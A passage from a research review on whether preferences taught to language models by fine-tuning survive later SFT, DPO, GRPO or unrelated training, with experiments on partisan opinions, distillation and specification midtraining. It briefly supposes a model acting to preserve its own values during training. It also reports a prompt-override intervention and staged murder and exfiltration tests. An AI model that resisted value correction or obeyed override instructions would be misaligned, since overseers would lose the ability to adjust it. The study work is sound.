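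The full theory, which adds the effects of similar prompts and varied wording, predicts a stronger rebound after narrow training, in which the desired answers are all alike. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers rewritten in ten styles. At matched safety levels, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. If the same holds for preferences, those trained with the single-letter answers used in utility control may fade faster than those trained with more varied answers.

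The narrow sets also did worse when the later training used Alpaca, which has no particular connection with safety. This comes close to the neutral test that the earlier rebound experiments lacked. But Huang and colleagues had trained every model on Alpaca before the safety training, and returning to the same data could restore the earlier behaviour even if models have no general tendency to return to it.

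### Telling the accounts apart

The most informative test would be to see which way a model moves when its later training is unrelated to the installed preference. Existing surveys of fine-tuned models provide only weak evidence. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with their source models. Misalignment scores rose on average in many categories, but both families became safer on copyright, and the size and direction of the changes varied widely. These results fit dilution somewhat better than a uniform pull, but elasticity could also produce a mixed pattern if the pretrained models were safer on some topics.

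A better experiment would use two models, one that originally chooses the kayak 20% of the time and another that chooses it 90% of the time. Each would have had the same rate when it was a raw text predictor as when it was a finished assistant. A researcher would train both to choose the kayak 60% of the time, then give them the same neutral training. If elasticity is right, the first model's rate should fall and the second's should rise. If dilution is right, both rates should move in whatever direction the data favours, or hardly move. The target should lie between the two original rates because if both models had started below it, a fall in both would fit either theory.

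The main difficulty is finding neutral data, because ordinary text resembles pretraining text and could move a model towards its pretraining preferences just by teaching them again. The researcher would need several datasets that favour different preferences. Elasticity is the better explanation if each model returns to its own earlier preferences whichever dataset it is trained on, while dilution is the better explanation if the resulting preferences vary with the dataset.

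| Account | Expected result of neutral training | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Each model moves towards its own pretraining preferences | Stronger return with larger models and more pretraining |
| Rerouting | Old behaviour may return, or new behaviour may appear | The installed change remains inside the model, and relearning is fast |
| Coverage | Little change where the installation reached | Old preferences already present in other situations right after installation |
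| Dilution | Movement in the direction of the data, or very little | A different dataset leads to a different destination |

More than one account could be right about the same model. For example, later data might dilute the fine-tuned preference on A-or-B questions, while the earlier preference survives in essays because the original fine-tuning never changed it there. A model might also act to preserve its current values during training, which would be a fifth mechanism.

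## Experiments that train against newly taught opinions

The rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues measured sentiment and safety. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test of opposing training on opinions. It taught models the survey answers of one group of Americans and then trained them on the answers of an opposing group. In the second round, SFT easily overwrote the first opinions, while DPO and RL often left much of them in place.

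### Installing a partisan lean

The questions come from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked American survey panels between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues kept only questions where two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. That left 200 questions dividing Democrats from Republicans, 156 dividing college graduates from people with at most a high school education, and 104 dividing evangelical Protestants from everyone else. On many of these questions, the two groups' overall answers are distributed similarly, so the "Republican answer" was often chosen by many Democrats too.

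They trained on half the questions in each set and held back the rest. Each training question appeared in 25 reworded versions, which gave 2,500 examples for party. They then made eleven copies of the data that differed only in p, the share of examples labelled with the first group's answer (for party, the Democratic answer). The value of p ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

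The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, all pretrained but not post-trained. Before training, they chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, whatever it was. Every model therefore began with SFT, to learn to answer with an option number. The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a form of RL that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

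The main measure is an agreement score:

Agr(p) = n₁(p) / (n₁(p) + n₂(p))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first or the second group's most common answer. Answers that match neither group drop out. For party, 0 is fully Republican, 1 is fully Democratic and 0.5 is neutral. A second score records whether a model leans further than its data:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5

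Llama scored 0.72 after SFT on data that was 60% Democratic, for example, so its amplification was 0.12, or 12 points. Llama's average amplification on party across the unbalanced mixtures was 13.8 points after SFT, 17.9 after SFT and DPO, and 0.2 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. Part of the SFT figure comes from the scoring, which counts only the top answer. A model that gave the Democratic option a probability of 60% on every question would score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but was smaller, and it fell most for SFT. Amplification mostly disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

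The lean also spread, more weakly, to the held-back questions. Similarly, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports that partisan feedback pushed Qwen models apart even on issues the feedback didn't cover, although the direction was less consistent for GPT-OSS.

The later experiments test the durability of opinions mixed with a habit of picking certain numbers. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training data mostly reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. A model that had learned to consider a policy "very harmful" would choose those words in any position, so these models had partly learned which number to pick for each question. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the trained lean, slightly for SFT and a great deal for other paths. Averaging over both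 orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they measured utilities, would have cancelled much of the effect of option order.

### Training the lean away

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a lean. They first trained Llama with SFT on each of the eleven party mixtures, which produced models with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each model on all eleven mixtures again, using each method in turn for this last stage.

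The differences are clearest at the two extreme starting points. In the table, "neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6, and the percentages are the Democratic share of the final training data.

| Final stage | Start: all-Republican SFT (score 0.00) | Start: all-Democratic SFT (score 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Republican up to 40%, neutral at 50%, Democratic from 60% | Republican up to 40%, neutral at 50%, Democratic from 60% |
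| DPO | Republican up to 60%, neutral at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Republican up to 30%, Democratic from 40% |
| GRPO | Republican at every share, including 100% | Neutral up to 20%, Democratic from 30% |

A model's political leaning before a second round of supervised fine-tuning has little effect on its leaning afterward. All eleven Llama models crossed the neutral point when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic, and so did all eleven versions of Qwen and OLMo. Models therefore keep almost none of their earlier leaning when the new data is balanced.

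DPO on balanced data left the models near their original preferences. Moving an extreme model back to neutral took a clear majority of opposing answers in the training data, and a stronger original lean required a larger majority. GRPO had even less effect on extreme models, and it could not reverse the all-Republican model's preference even when it rewarded only Democratic answers.

Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When SFT and DPO came first and GRPO last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models could not reach neutrality with any final mixture. With GRPO before DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. When only one stage followed SFT, at most two models per family failed. Some of the extra persistence on the longer paths may come from repeated training rather than from the combination of methods. Liu and colleagues used the original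 mixture for every stage before the last, so a model on a three-stage path was trained toward its lean twice before the stage meant to remove it.

The training path that ended in GRPO after DPO amplified its training data the least, but its existing lean was also the hardest to remove. A developer who looked only at amplification would have picked this path as the safest option.

### Why the methods differ

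The loss functions predict most of this pattern. SFT moves the model towards the mixture in the data wherever it started, much as the simple formula of Huang and colleagues predicts.

DPO compares the model with a frozen reference copy, which here is the model as it stood when the DPO stage began. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) ] )

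where π is the model's probability of an answer, π_ref is the reference copy's, β is a constant that sets how closely the model stays to the reference, and σ is the logistic function. The loss depends on how much the odds between the two answers have changed since the stage began, not on the odds themselves.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect DPO training would end. If a share α of the raters prefer w, then

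π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

With balanced data, α is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the original odds do not change. Suppose a Republican-trained model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues set β at 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Data that is 60% Democratic multiplies the odds by about 58, which raises the probability to only about 5%. At 70%, the multiplier is about 4,800 and the probability reaches 83%. The 0.1% starting figure is made up, but the predicted tipping point is close to the one in the table.

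Real DPO runs stop well short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues trained models on a standard set of human preferences. By the time the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the models had initially misranked. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the gap on pairs the models already ranked correctly.

GRPO preserves opinions for a different reason. Liu and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so nothing in the loss tied the model to its starting point. For each question, the procedure picked one group's answer as the target, with probability p for the Democratic one. It then sampled eight answers from the model, rewarded those that matched the target, and computed an advantage for each:

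Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

GRPO makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive. If all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls this a zero-variance prompt. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model already gives, and the all-Republican model had nearly stopped giving Democratic ones. A model that gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of giving it at least once in eight tries. At 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%.

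Balanced data creates another obstacle. If a sample contains both answers, Democratic and Republican targets push the model equally in opposite directions, so their effects cancel on average whatever the model's current leaning. SFT on the same data would pull the model towards a 50% chance of giving either answer.

GRPO may struggle after DPO because DPO leaves the model confident, and a confident model's answers vary too little for GRPO to work with. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (probability spread evenly over the answer options) to 1 (certainty). When every training stage used balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. All these models had roughly neutral agreement scores, but the SFT model had low confidence on most questions, while the model trained with all three methods had high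 confidence on nearly all of them and its answers happened to favor each party about equally often.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO, and this may confound the results. Developers often use lower rates for preference training, but higher rates for DPO or GRPO might have removed more of the taught opinions. The learning rate alone can't explain the DPO results, because DPO changed the models' opinions a lot once the data was lopsided enough, but it is harder to rule out as the explanation for the GRPO results.

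### Models with similar scores and different histories

The next experiment asked how easily someone could dislodge the preferences that these models ended up with. Liu and colleagues applied five interventions to 297 versions of Llama that had gone through two or three stages of training on party opinions:

- Endorsement adds a sentence to the prompt saying that most people, or researchers, give the opposing answer.
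- Override tells the model to disregard earlier instructions and output the number of the opposing answer.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations, pointing from one party's answers towards the other's.
- Scaling keeps only half of the weight change made by the last training stage.
- Opposing training fine-tunes the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers, taken from questions outside the test set.

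The first three act while the model is answering, and the other two change its weights. The measure is the flip rate:

Flip rate = (answers that switch from the favoured group's to the opposing group's) / (answers that matched the favoured group before the intervention)

The table gives average flip rates, grouped by the model's lean after the first and last stages. All columns except the final one cover two-stage paths.

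| First lean → final lean | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Scaling | Opposing training | Opposing training, three-stage paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican → Republican | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Neutral → Democratic | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Republican → Democratic | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

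The last three rows all describe models that now give mostly Democratic answers. Those that began as Republican change the least under prompts and steering, but halving their last update flips 59% of their Democratic answers, compared with 1% for models that were Democratic from the start. On three-stage paths, 40 opposing examples flip 83%, compared with 28%.

This is the study's most useful result for utility control. Two models could match a citizen assembly equally well and resist the same adversarial prompts, yet a few dozen training examples would return one of them to its old preferences. A developer could not detect this difference from the agreement score.

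Any model that scores above 0.6 counts as "Democratic", so the groups may differ in how strongly they lean as well as in their history. The scaling result is also less surprising than it looks, because halving the last update moves the weights halfway back to the previous stage, where an already Democratic model was also Democratic. Scaling does show that the reversal depended on the full size of the last update.

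Reversals made with SFT also held better than those made with DPO. On two-stage paths, scaling flipped 38% of answers in models that SFT had turned from Republican to Democratic, and 94% in models that DPO had turned. Opposing training flipped 21% and 63%. It flipped 19% in models that had received Republican SFT twice, so a reversal by SFT was nearly as durable against opposing training as an opinion that had never changed. For reversals from Democratic to Republican, the figures were 24% for SFT and 48% for DPO, compared with 12% for models that stayed Democratic. Each average covers only three to five models.

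The low flip rates under prompts may not reflect firm opinions. These models had learned to answer survey questions and little else, so some may simply have been bad at following instructions. The models with a neutral first stage had also trained on contradictory labels, which probably left their answers less certain and easier to flip. One-sided training seems to have a similar effect elsewhere. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that it makes the opposite side of a cultural value harder to elicit by instruction.

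The pattern for the two weight-changing interventions held in all three model families. In Qwen, opposing training flipped 20% of answers when later stages had preserved the first lean and 55% when they had changed it, compared with 26% and 64% in OLMo. Endorsement and override also worked best in every family on models with a neutral first stage, but steering showed no consistent pattern.

Rerouting fits how easily the reversed models could be turned back better than elasticity does. It would leave the effects of the Republican training largely intact after the Democratic training, so a small change could bring them back. Elasticity in its original form does not explain the result, because it predicts a return towards the pretrained model. The pretrained models had no measurable opinion, and the reversed models went back to the first opinion they had learned in fine-tuning.

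### Passing opinions on to other models

A preference taught to one model can also pass to another model trained on its answers. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher", a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets that contain no opinion questions: WinoGrande (commonsense sentence puzzles), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). They trained three smaller models on the answers and measured the difference in agreement score between students of opposite teachers.

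The teachers differed by an average of 62.8 points on the questions their training had covered. The gap between the students was 3.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.6 for OLMo-2-1B, or 2% to 9% of the gap between the teachers. Scores in the main experiments varied between random seeds by a standard deviation of 1 to 8 points, so a single gap of this size would be weak evidence. The better evidence is that the average gap was positive for every training path, task set, type of opinion and student model.

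Some of the transfer on WinoGrande could come from its numbered answer options, which the opinion questions also use. Paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". But opinions also transferred through MMLU, which uses letters, and GSM8K, which uses written solutions. A developer who distils from a politically slanted teacher should probably check the student for the same slant, though distillation would be a poor way to preserve a preference on purpose.

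### Preference training and free-form opinions

Forced choices between numbered options are a narrow test. A year earlier, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) had studied opinions in ordinary prose, following models through SFT and then preference training. It used 550 open questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. On a sample of 100 answers, its classifications agreed with those of two of the researchers 92% of the time.

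The first of their two measures is drift magnitude:

M_s = v_s(end) − v_s(start)

where v_s is the average probability of stance s on a topic at the start or end of a training phase. The second is drift time, the fraction of the phase that passes before the stance gets close to its most extreme value. If a model goes from 20% to 58% neutral and gets most of the way there in the first tenth of training, its drift magnitude is 0.38 and its drift time about 0.1.

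Bhatia and colleagues used SFT to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters separately on two datasets, neither designed to teach views on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The results differed because about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

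They then trained the models on two widely used datasets with three preference methods: DPO, a simplified variant called SimPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Stances mostly stayed near where SFT had left them, and most shifts were smaller than those from SFT. The paper's description of "minimal to no" drift is a little strong, though, since support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO in one set of runs.

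Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this explanation, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When DPO favoured the opposing answers, the WildChat-trained Llama's opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 and its opposition to immigration by 0.46. The increases were only 0.01 and 0.08 under PPO, and 0.00 and 0.02 under SimPO.

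The paper concludes that PPO largely preserves the values that SFT sets, but in the appendix results for the Alpaca-trained Llama, PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on eight of the eleven topics, including a rise of 0.54 for economic policy. The appendix prints identical magnitudes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, which looks like a copying error, so it isn't certain which model the figures describe. In either case, they count against relying on PPO to preserve opinions.

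The result of Chen and colleagues accounts for both studies' findings, which conflict less than their headlines suggest. If the chosen answer is no more likely than the rejected one to support immigration, the data is balanced on that issue, and DPO should have little effect on the model's stance. DPO can reverse the stance if nearly all the chosen answers oppose immigration, as it did in Liu's models when at least 80% of the data was Democratic. The claim that "SFT sets the values" therefore depends partly on which preference datasets developers happen to use.

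SFT's influence does not come simply from being first. When Liu and colleagues followed one round of SFT with another, the second overwrote the first. Bhatia and colleagues did not test a second round of SFT.

Some evidence from much larger models suggests that SFT produces most of post-training's effect on behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage, and these models scored much like the finished ones on tests of safety, misbehaviour and cheating. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families, and they did not measure opinions. The comparison also cannot show whether later training would have removed a preference if the training data had contradicted that preference.

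### Opinions taught by fine-tuning and older preferences

Liu's models had only just learned, from a few thousand examples, the opinions that the experiments then trained against. A commercial assistant's preferences come from trillions of tokens of pretraining and many stages of post-training. The experiments therefore show how one round of fine-tuning overwrites another, but not whether preferences from pretraining would return after utility control.

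One side analysis comes closer. Liu and colleagues repeated the training paths with finished assistants from the same three model families, which already had political leanings. After SFT alone, the assistants and the base models had almost the same scores, differing by 0.02 on average across the eleven mixtures. The differences were larger after DPO or GRPO, especially when the data was mostly Republican. The researchers suggest that the assistants' original leanings may explain this. If so, an older preference no longer showed in the agreement score after SFT but still influenced later training. That would be an important finding for utility control, but it rests on averages over three models, and the comparison was not designed to test it.

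The utility control experiment used a loss much like that of SFT, applied to a finished assistant. Liu's results suggest that preferences installed this way would be vulnerable to later SFT on contradictory choices and less vulnerable to DPO or GRPO on neutral data. These results are a rough guide at best, because the opinion models learned answers to at most 100 questions per topic, partly as option numbers, while the retrained Llama learned something like an ordering of 373 outcomes. Contradicting a few of Llama's choices might change only those choices or shift the whole ranking.

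## Experiments with later training on unrelated tasks

Most people who fine-tune a language model are not trying to change its values. A company might train it on support tickets, or a hospital on discharge notes, that do not mention kayaks or citizen assemblies. If such training erases installed preferences, developers would have to repeat utility control after every update.

In some experiments, training on a few thousand harmless examples removed most of an installed behaviour, but in others the behaviour barely changed. The experiments measured conduct in staged scenarios, compassion towards animals, the length of answers and how well a model predicts text, but none measured fitted utilities.

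### Washing out a philosophy

The most direct test is in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, by de la Fuente and Conmy. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that Chloe Li and colleagues had released with a method called Model Spec Midtraining (May 2026). The method midtrains a model on synthetic documents about a model specification, a document that describes how a model should think and behave. It then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that put the specification into practice. One version went through both stages, and the other had only the SFT.

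The specification in this case was a philosophy centred on impermanence, meant to make self-interested misbehaviour less likely. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote the SFT answers. The test places the model being tested in staged scenarios where it can commit murder or exfiltration (smuggling material out without permission), with 300 runs of each. The score is the average of the two rates, so a lower score means the philosophy was installed more strongly. Qwen3-32B scored between 40% and 46% before any of this training. In one side-by-side comparison, the SFT-only version scored 12.3% and the midtrained version 4.3%.

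De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic instructions with answers written by Qwen3-32B. Harmful actions became more common again in both. At its worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of the installed change and the midtrained model 39%. Their general ability, however, recovered. The specification training had cut the SFT-only model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from about 70% to 46%. The later training restored much of that accuracy, so a developer who tracked only GPQA would have missed the increase in harmful actions.

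Each model was run only once, with one random seed. Picking the worst point on a noisy curve also exaggerates the loss somewhat. The midtrained model had received more total training on the specification, so its better retention could come from the amount of training as well as the stage.

The method of later training also affected how much the behaviour weakened. Both models had learned the philosophy through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the later training continued to adjust those same weights. In a follow-up comparison, this weakened the behaviour more than merging the added weights into the model and training a new set, and more than training all the weights at a low learning rate. A customer who downloads merged weights and trains them further might therefore weaken the behaviour less than the main results suggest.

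The prompts in the later data had nothing to do with impermanence, but the answers seem to have come from Qwen3-32B as it was before the specification training. If so, each example would have trained the model towards its old way of responding. Dilution would then predict a return to earlier behaviour, as elasticity does. Answers from an unrelated model would have made it easier to tell the two explanations apart.

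### Replay during training and after it

De la Fuente and Conmy also tried replay, mixing general examples into the targeted training. They shuffled 2,956 generic instructions, answered by Qwen3-32B, into the 9,963 examples written by Claude Opus. They compared this with a model that first learned the philosophy and then trained on generic answers.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Harmful-action score |
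|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Opus examples with Qwen's answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Opus examples first, Qwen's answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The mixed model's result is an average over three seeds. The last row comes from an earlier series of runs, and the paper gives its murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another. Both figures are far above the mixed model's 5%, so the contrast holds, though its exact size is uncertain.

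A simple explanation for why order matters is that the specification examples in a mixed dataset keep correcting the model whenever the generic ones pull it away from the specification. Once the specification examples stop, nothing corrects it. The source of the generic answers also matters. When Claude Sonnet wrote the answers to the same prompts, the harmful-action score stayed at 1%, but GPQA accuracy was only 39%. Replay apparently restores ability because the model keeps training on its own style of reasoning.

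The philosophy may also have become tied to the style of the Opus answers, so that bringing back Qwen's style brought back Qwen's conduct. Mixed training could avoid this by teaching the model when to use each style. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test this explanation, but they warn that replay may protect reasoning on generic prompts while leaving it impaired on prompts related to the specification.

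Utility control already includes something like replay, because its second loss keeps the model close to its original state on ordinary text. The table suggests that this protects abilities well during installation, but it doesn't show whether it also protects the preferences from later training. De la Fuente and Conmy report that models trained with replay held up better in later training than models trained with SFT alone, but most of the supporting runs used one seed, and they describe those comparisons as suggestive.

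### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two ways of teaching a value. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either about 2,500 synthetic documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs, all favourable to animals. The documents, which included policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, contained no moral instructions and presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account.

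The ANIMA test has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to relocate a colony of foxes from a park and asks for good strategies. A second language model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and whether it offers less harmful options. The final score is the average. After the compassion training, Brazilek and Tidmarsh fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

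| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The paper makes two claims about this outcome that appear to conflict, but the results section shows that they rest on different comparisons. The abstract says that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, referring to the gap between training on documents and training on question-and-answer pairs, which did close. The list of contributions says that the increase in compassion survives later fine-tuning. That claim rests on a control model, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated examples, a model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%.

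So later training removed the documents' advantage over question-and-answer pairs, but not all of their effect. The word "robust" in the paper's list of contributions is still too strong for a score that fell from 77% to between 52% and 56%. Calculating how much of the effect remained requires the control's score before the unrelated training, which the paper does not give. If that score was also about 45%, roughly a third of the effect remained.

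Another odd result in the table is that unrelated training raised the question-and-answer model's score by 11 points, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect is due to differences in format. Generic fine-tuning also raised the raw Llama model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, presumably because the model became better at answering questions of any kind. A compassion score could therefore hold steady even as the model becomes less compassionate, so the urban density control is more informative than the main comparison.

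The initial gap of 36 points is not a fair comparison of documents and question-and-answer pairs either, because the model trained on documents learned from 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). It learned from every token in the documents, while the model trained on pairs learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens.

Another possible problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same template, training on Gemini's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok's and 38.4% for Claude's. They suggest that Gemini may write better training data. It may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing.

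### Which unrelated data, and which method

The effect of later training can depend on which unrelated task is used. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a related study of animal compassion, compared later SFT on helpfulness data with later SFT on coding data. After helpfulness training, a model midtrained for compassion was 1.12 standard deviations less compassionate than a model that had never had the compassion training. After training on code, the difference between the two was not significant.

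The paper concludes that the subject of the later data is critical. But if the model was no more compassionate after training on code than an untrained model, retention would be near zero after coding and negative after helpfulness training. Helpfulness data may do extra harm because it teaches a model to put the user's request first, and an answer that dwells on the foxes' welfare does not quite do that.

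The evidence on reinforcement learning conflicts. In one of their experiments, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary SFT greatly reduced compassion, while GRPO with rewards for general helpfulness did not. Liu and colleagues similarly found in their opinion experiments that GRPO left extreme views in place. *Helpfulness Hurts*, however, calls GRPO "a particularly potent source of value erosion" and attributes this partly to rewards centred on human interests. Developers should not assume that RL will do little damage to installed values.

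Unrelated training can also change values that no one deliberately trained into the model. *VISA* (2026) reports sharp shifts on a four-dimensional scale of values after fine-tuning on factual material. Without a matched control, a researcher could easily mistake such a shift for reversion.

### Brevity written into the weights

Glass and colleagues installed behaviours by editing weights directly, so they could check whether later training undid the edit itself. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the edit's effect on brevity ranged from completely lost to stronger than before the training. The details of the edit partly explain this variation.

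The method first finds a direction d in the model's internal activations that separates brief answers from long ones. For a weight matrix W, the product dᵀW captures how strongly the matrix writes along that direction. The edit makes that part stronger:

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW

With a = 0.5, for example, the matrix writes along d one and a half times as strongly as before. After later training, a recovery ratio compares the three strengths:

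ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

If the edit raised the strength from 10 to 15 and later training brought it down to 14.9, ρ would be 2%. Every run in the study stayed below that. In the brevity runs with SFT, ρ never exceeded 0.1%, even for SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers returned to their original length.

Later training changed the weights along the edited direction, d, about three times as much as along a random direction, so this result was not due to training leaving d unchanged. However, almost none of that change pointed back towards the original weights. Behaviour and weights were also only weakly correlated across the 20 runs (0.23, not statistically significant). The result supports rerouting, but only for the two kinds of weight matrix that Glass and colleagues measured. They did not trace the new route or study behaviours installed by ordinary training,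 which may be spread less neatly across the weights.

An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concludes from the experiments that an edited behaviour persists if the new data does not contradict it and degrades if it does. The main evidence is a comparison with a second edit, which cut the same five models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. About 0.1% of the SFT data (roughly 260 of 262,144 examples) consisted of refusals, and SFT brought the rate back up to 61%. Average retention was 31% for this edit and 73% for the brevity edit.

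The rule is probably right as a tendency, but the brevity results don't fit it well. Comparatively little of the data encouraged long answers, yet Qwen3-14B and SOLAR lost most or all of the effect, while the three Llama models kept it. If the data alone determined the outcome, five models trained on the same examples should have changed in more similar ways.

The brevity figures are harder to interpret because Glass and colleagues report how long unedited models' answers were after RL but not after SFT. The overshoot in two Llama models suggests that SFT shortened answers by itself, in which case some of the apparent retention came from the later data. Glass and colleagues also did not vary the share of contradictory examples, so it is unclear from this study whether 260 refusals were many more than necessary or only just enough.

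### Why equal models forget at different rates

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained a series of small models from scratch and showed that two models can perform equally well at release but differ in what they retain after later training.

In their main example, the researchers pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on general web text, then trained it on music text, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied how much of the music text they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it. They trained every model on music until it stopped improving, and by then all the models predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models with more music text in their pretraining predicted music text better.

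The early exposure added to the total amount of music training, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version with a fixed budget in which each model saw every music text exactly once. Moving text from the dedicated music stage into pretraining made models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it, so timing matters separately from quantity. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, which makes most sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after later training.

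Their explanation uses a simplified network with two linear layers. Each feature's strength is the product of two weights, one from each layer (s = u · v). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. If both are zero, neither changes, so the network cannot learn a feature that is completely absent at the start of a training stage.

Suppose a feature is useful only for music. Ordinary pretraining never activates it, so its strength stays at zero. The music stage then has to change features that music shares with other subjects, and chemistry training reverses those changes. If a share α of the pretraining data is music instead, the feature has an effective strength of αβ, where β is its strength in music text alone. Once αβ is large enough for the network to learn the feature, the music stage can build on it. Chemistry text never activates that feature, so chemistry training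 does not change it.

On this account, a model could keep something for reasons that no test at release would reveal. However, real networks are not linear and start with random weights instead of exact zeros, so late training can create new features to some degree. The benefit was also less consistent in models with 1 billion parameters. Early exposure still helped with music, but it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one with one collection of instructions, though it did with a newer collection.

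Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a finished public model. They fine-tuned it on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its own instruction training. Its predictions worsened least on examples that the pretrained model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well, the decline was about a quarter as large for those the pretrained model had predicted well as for those it had predicted poorly.

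### Which conditions predicted survival

Contradiction in the later data is the most plausible predictor of whether a preference will fade, and the experiments with opposing opinions support this. But preferences can also fade with little or no contradiction. Two of five models lost most of their preference for brevity after training on data that hardly opposed it, and Qwen3-32B lost most of its preference for philosophy after training on instructions that never mentioned it. Checking a dataset for contradictory statements would miss what a model can learn from the style of the answers or from the habits of the model that wrote them.

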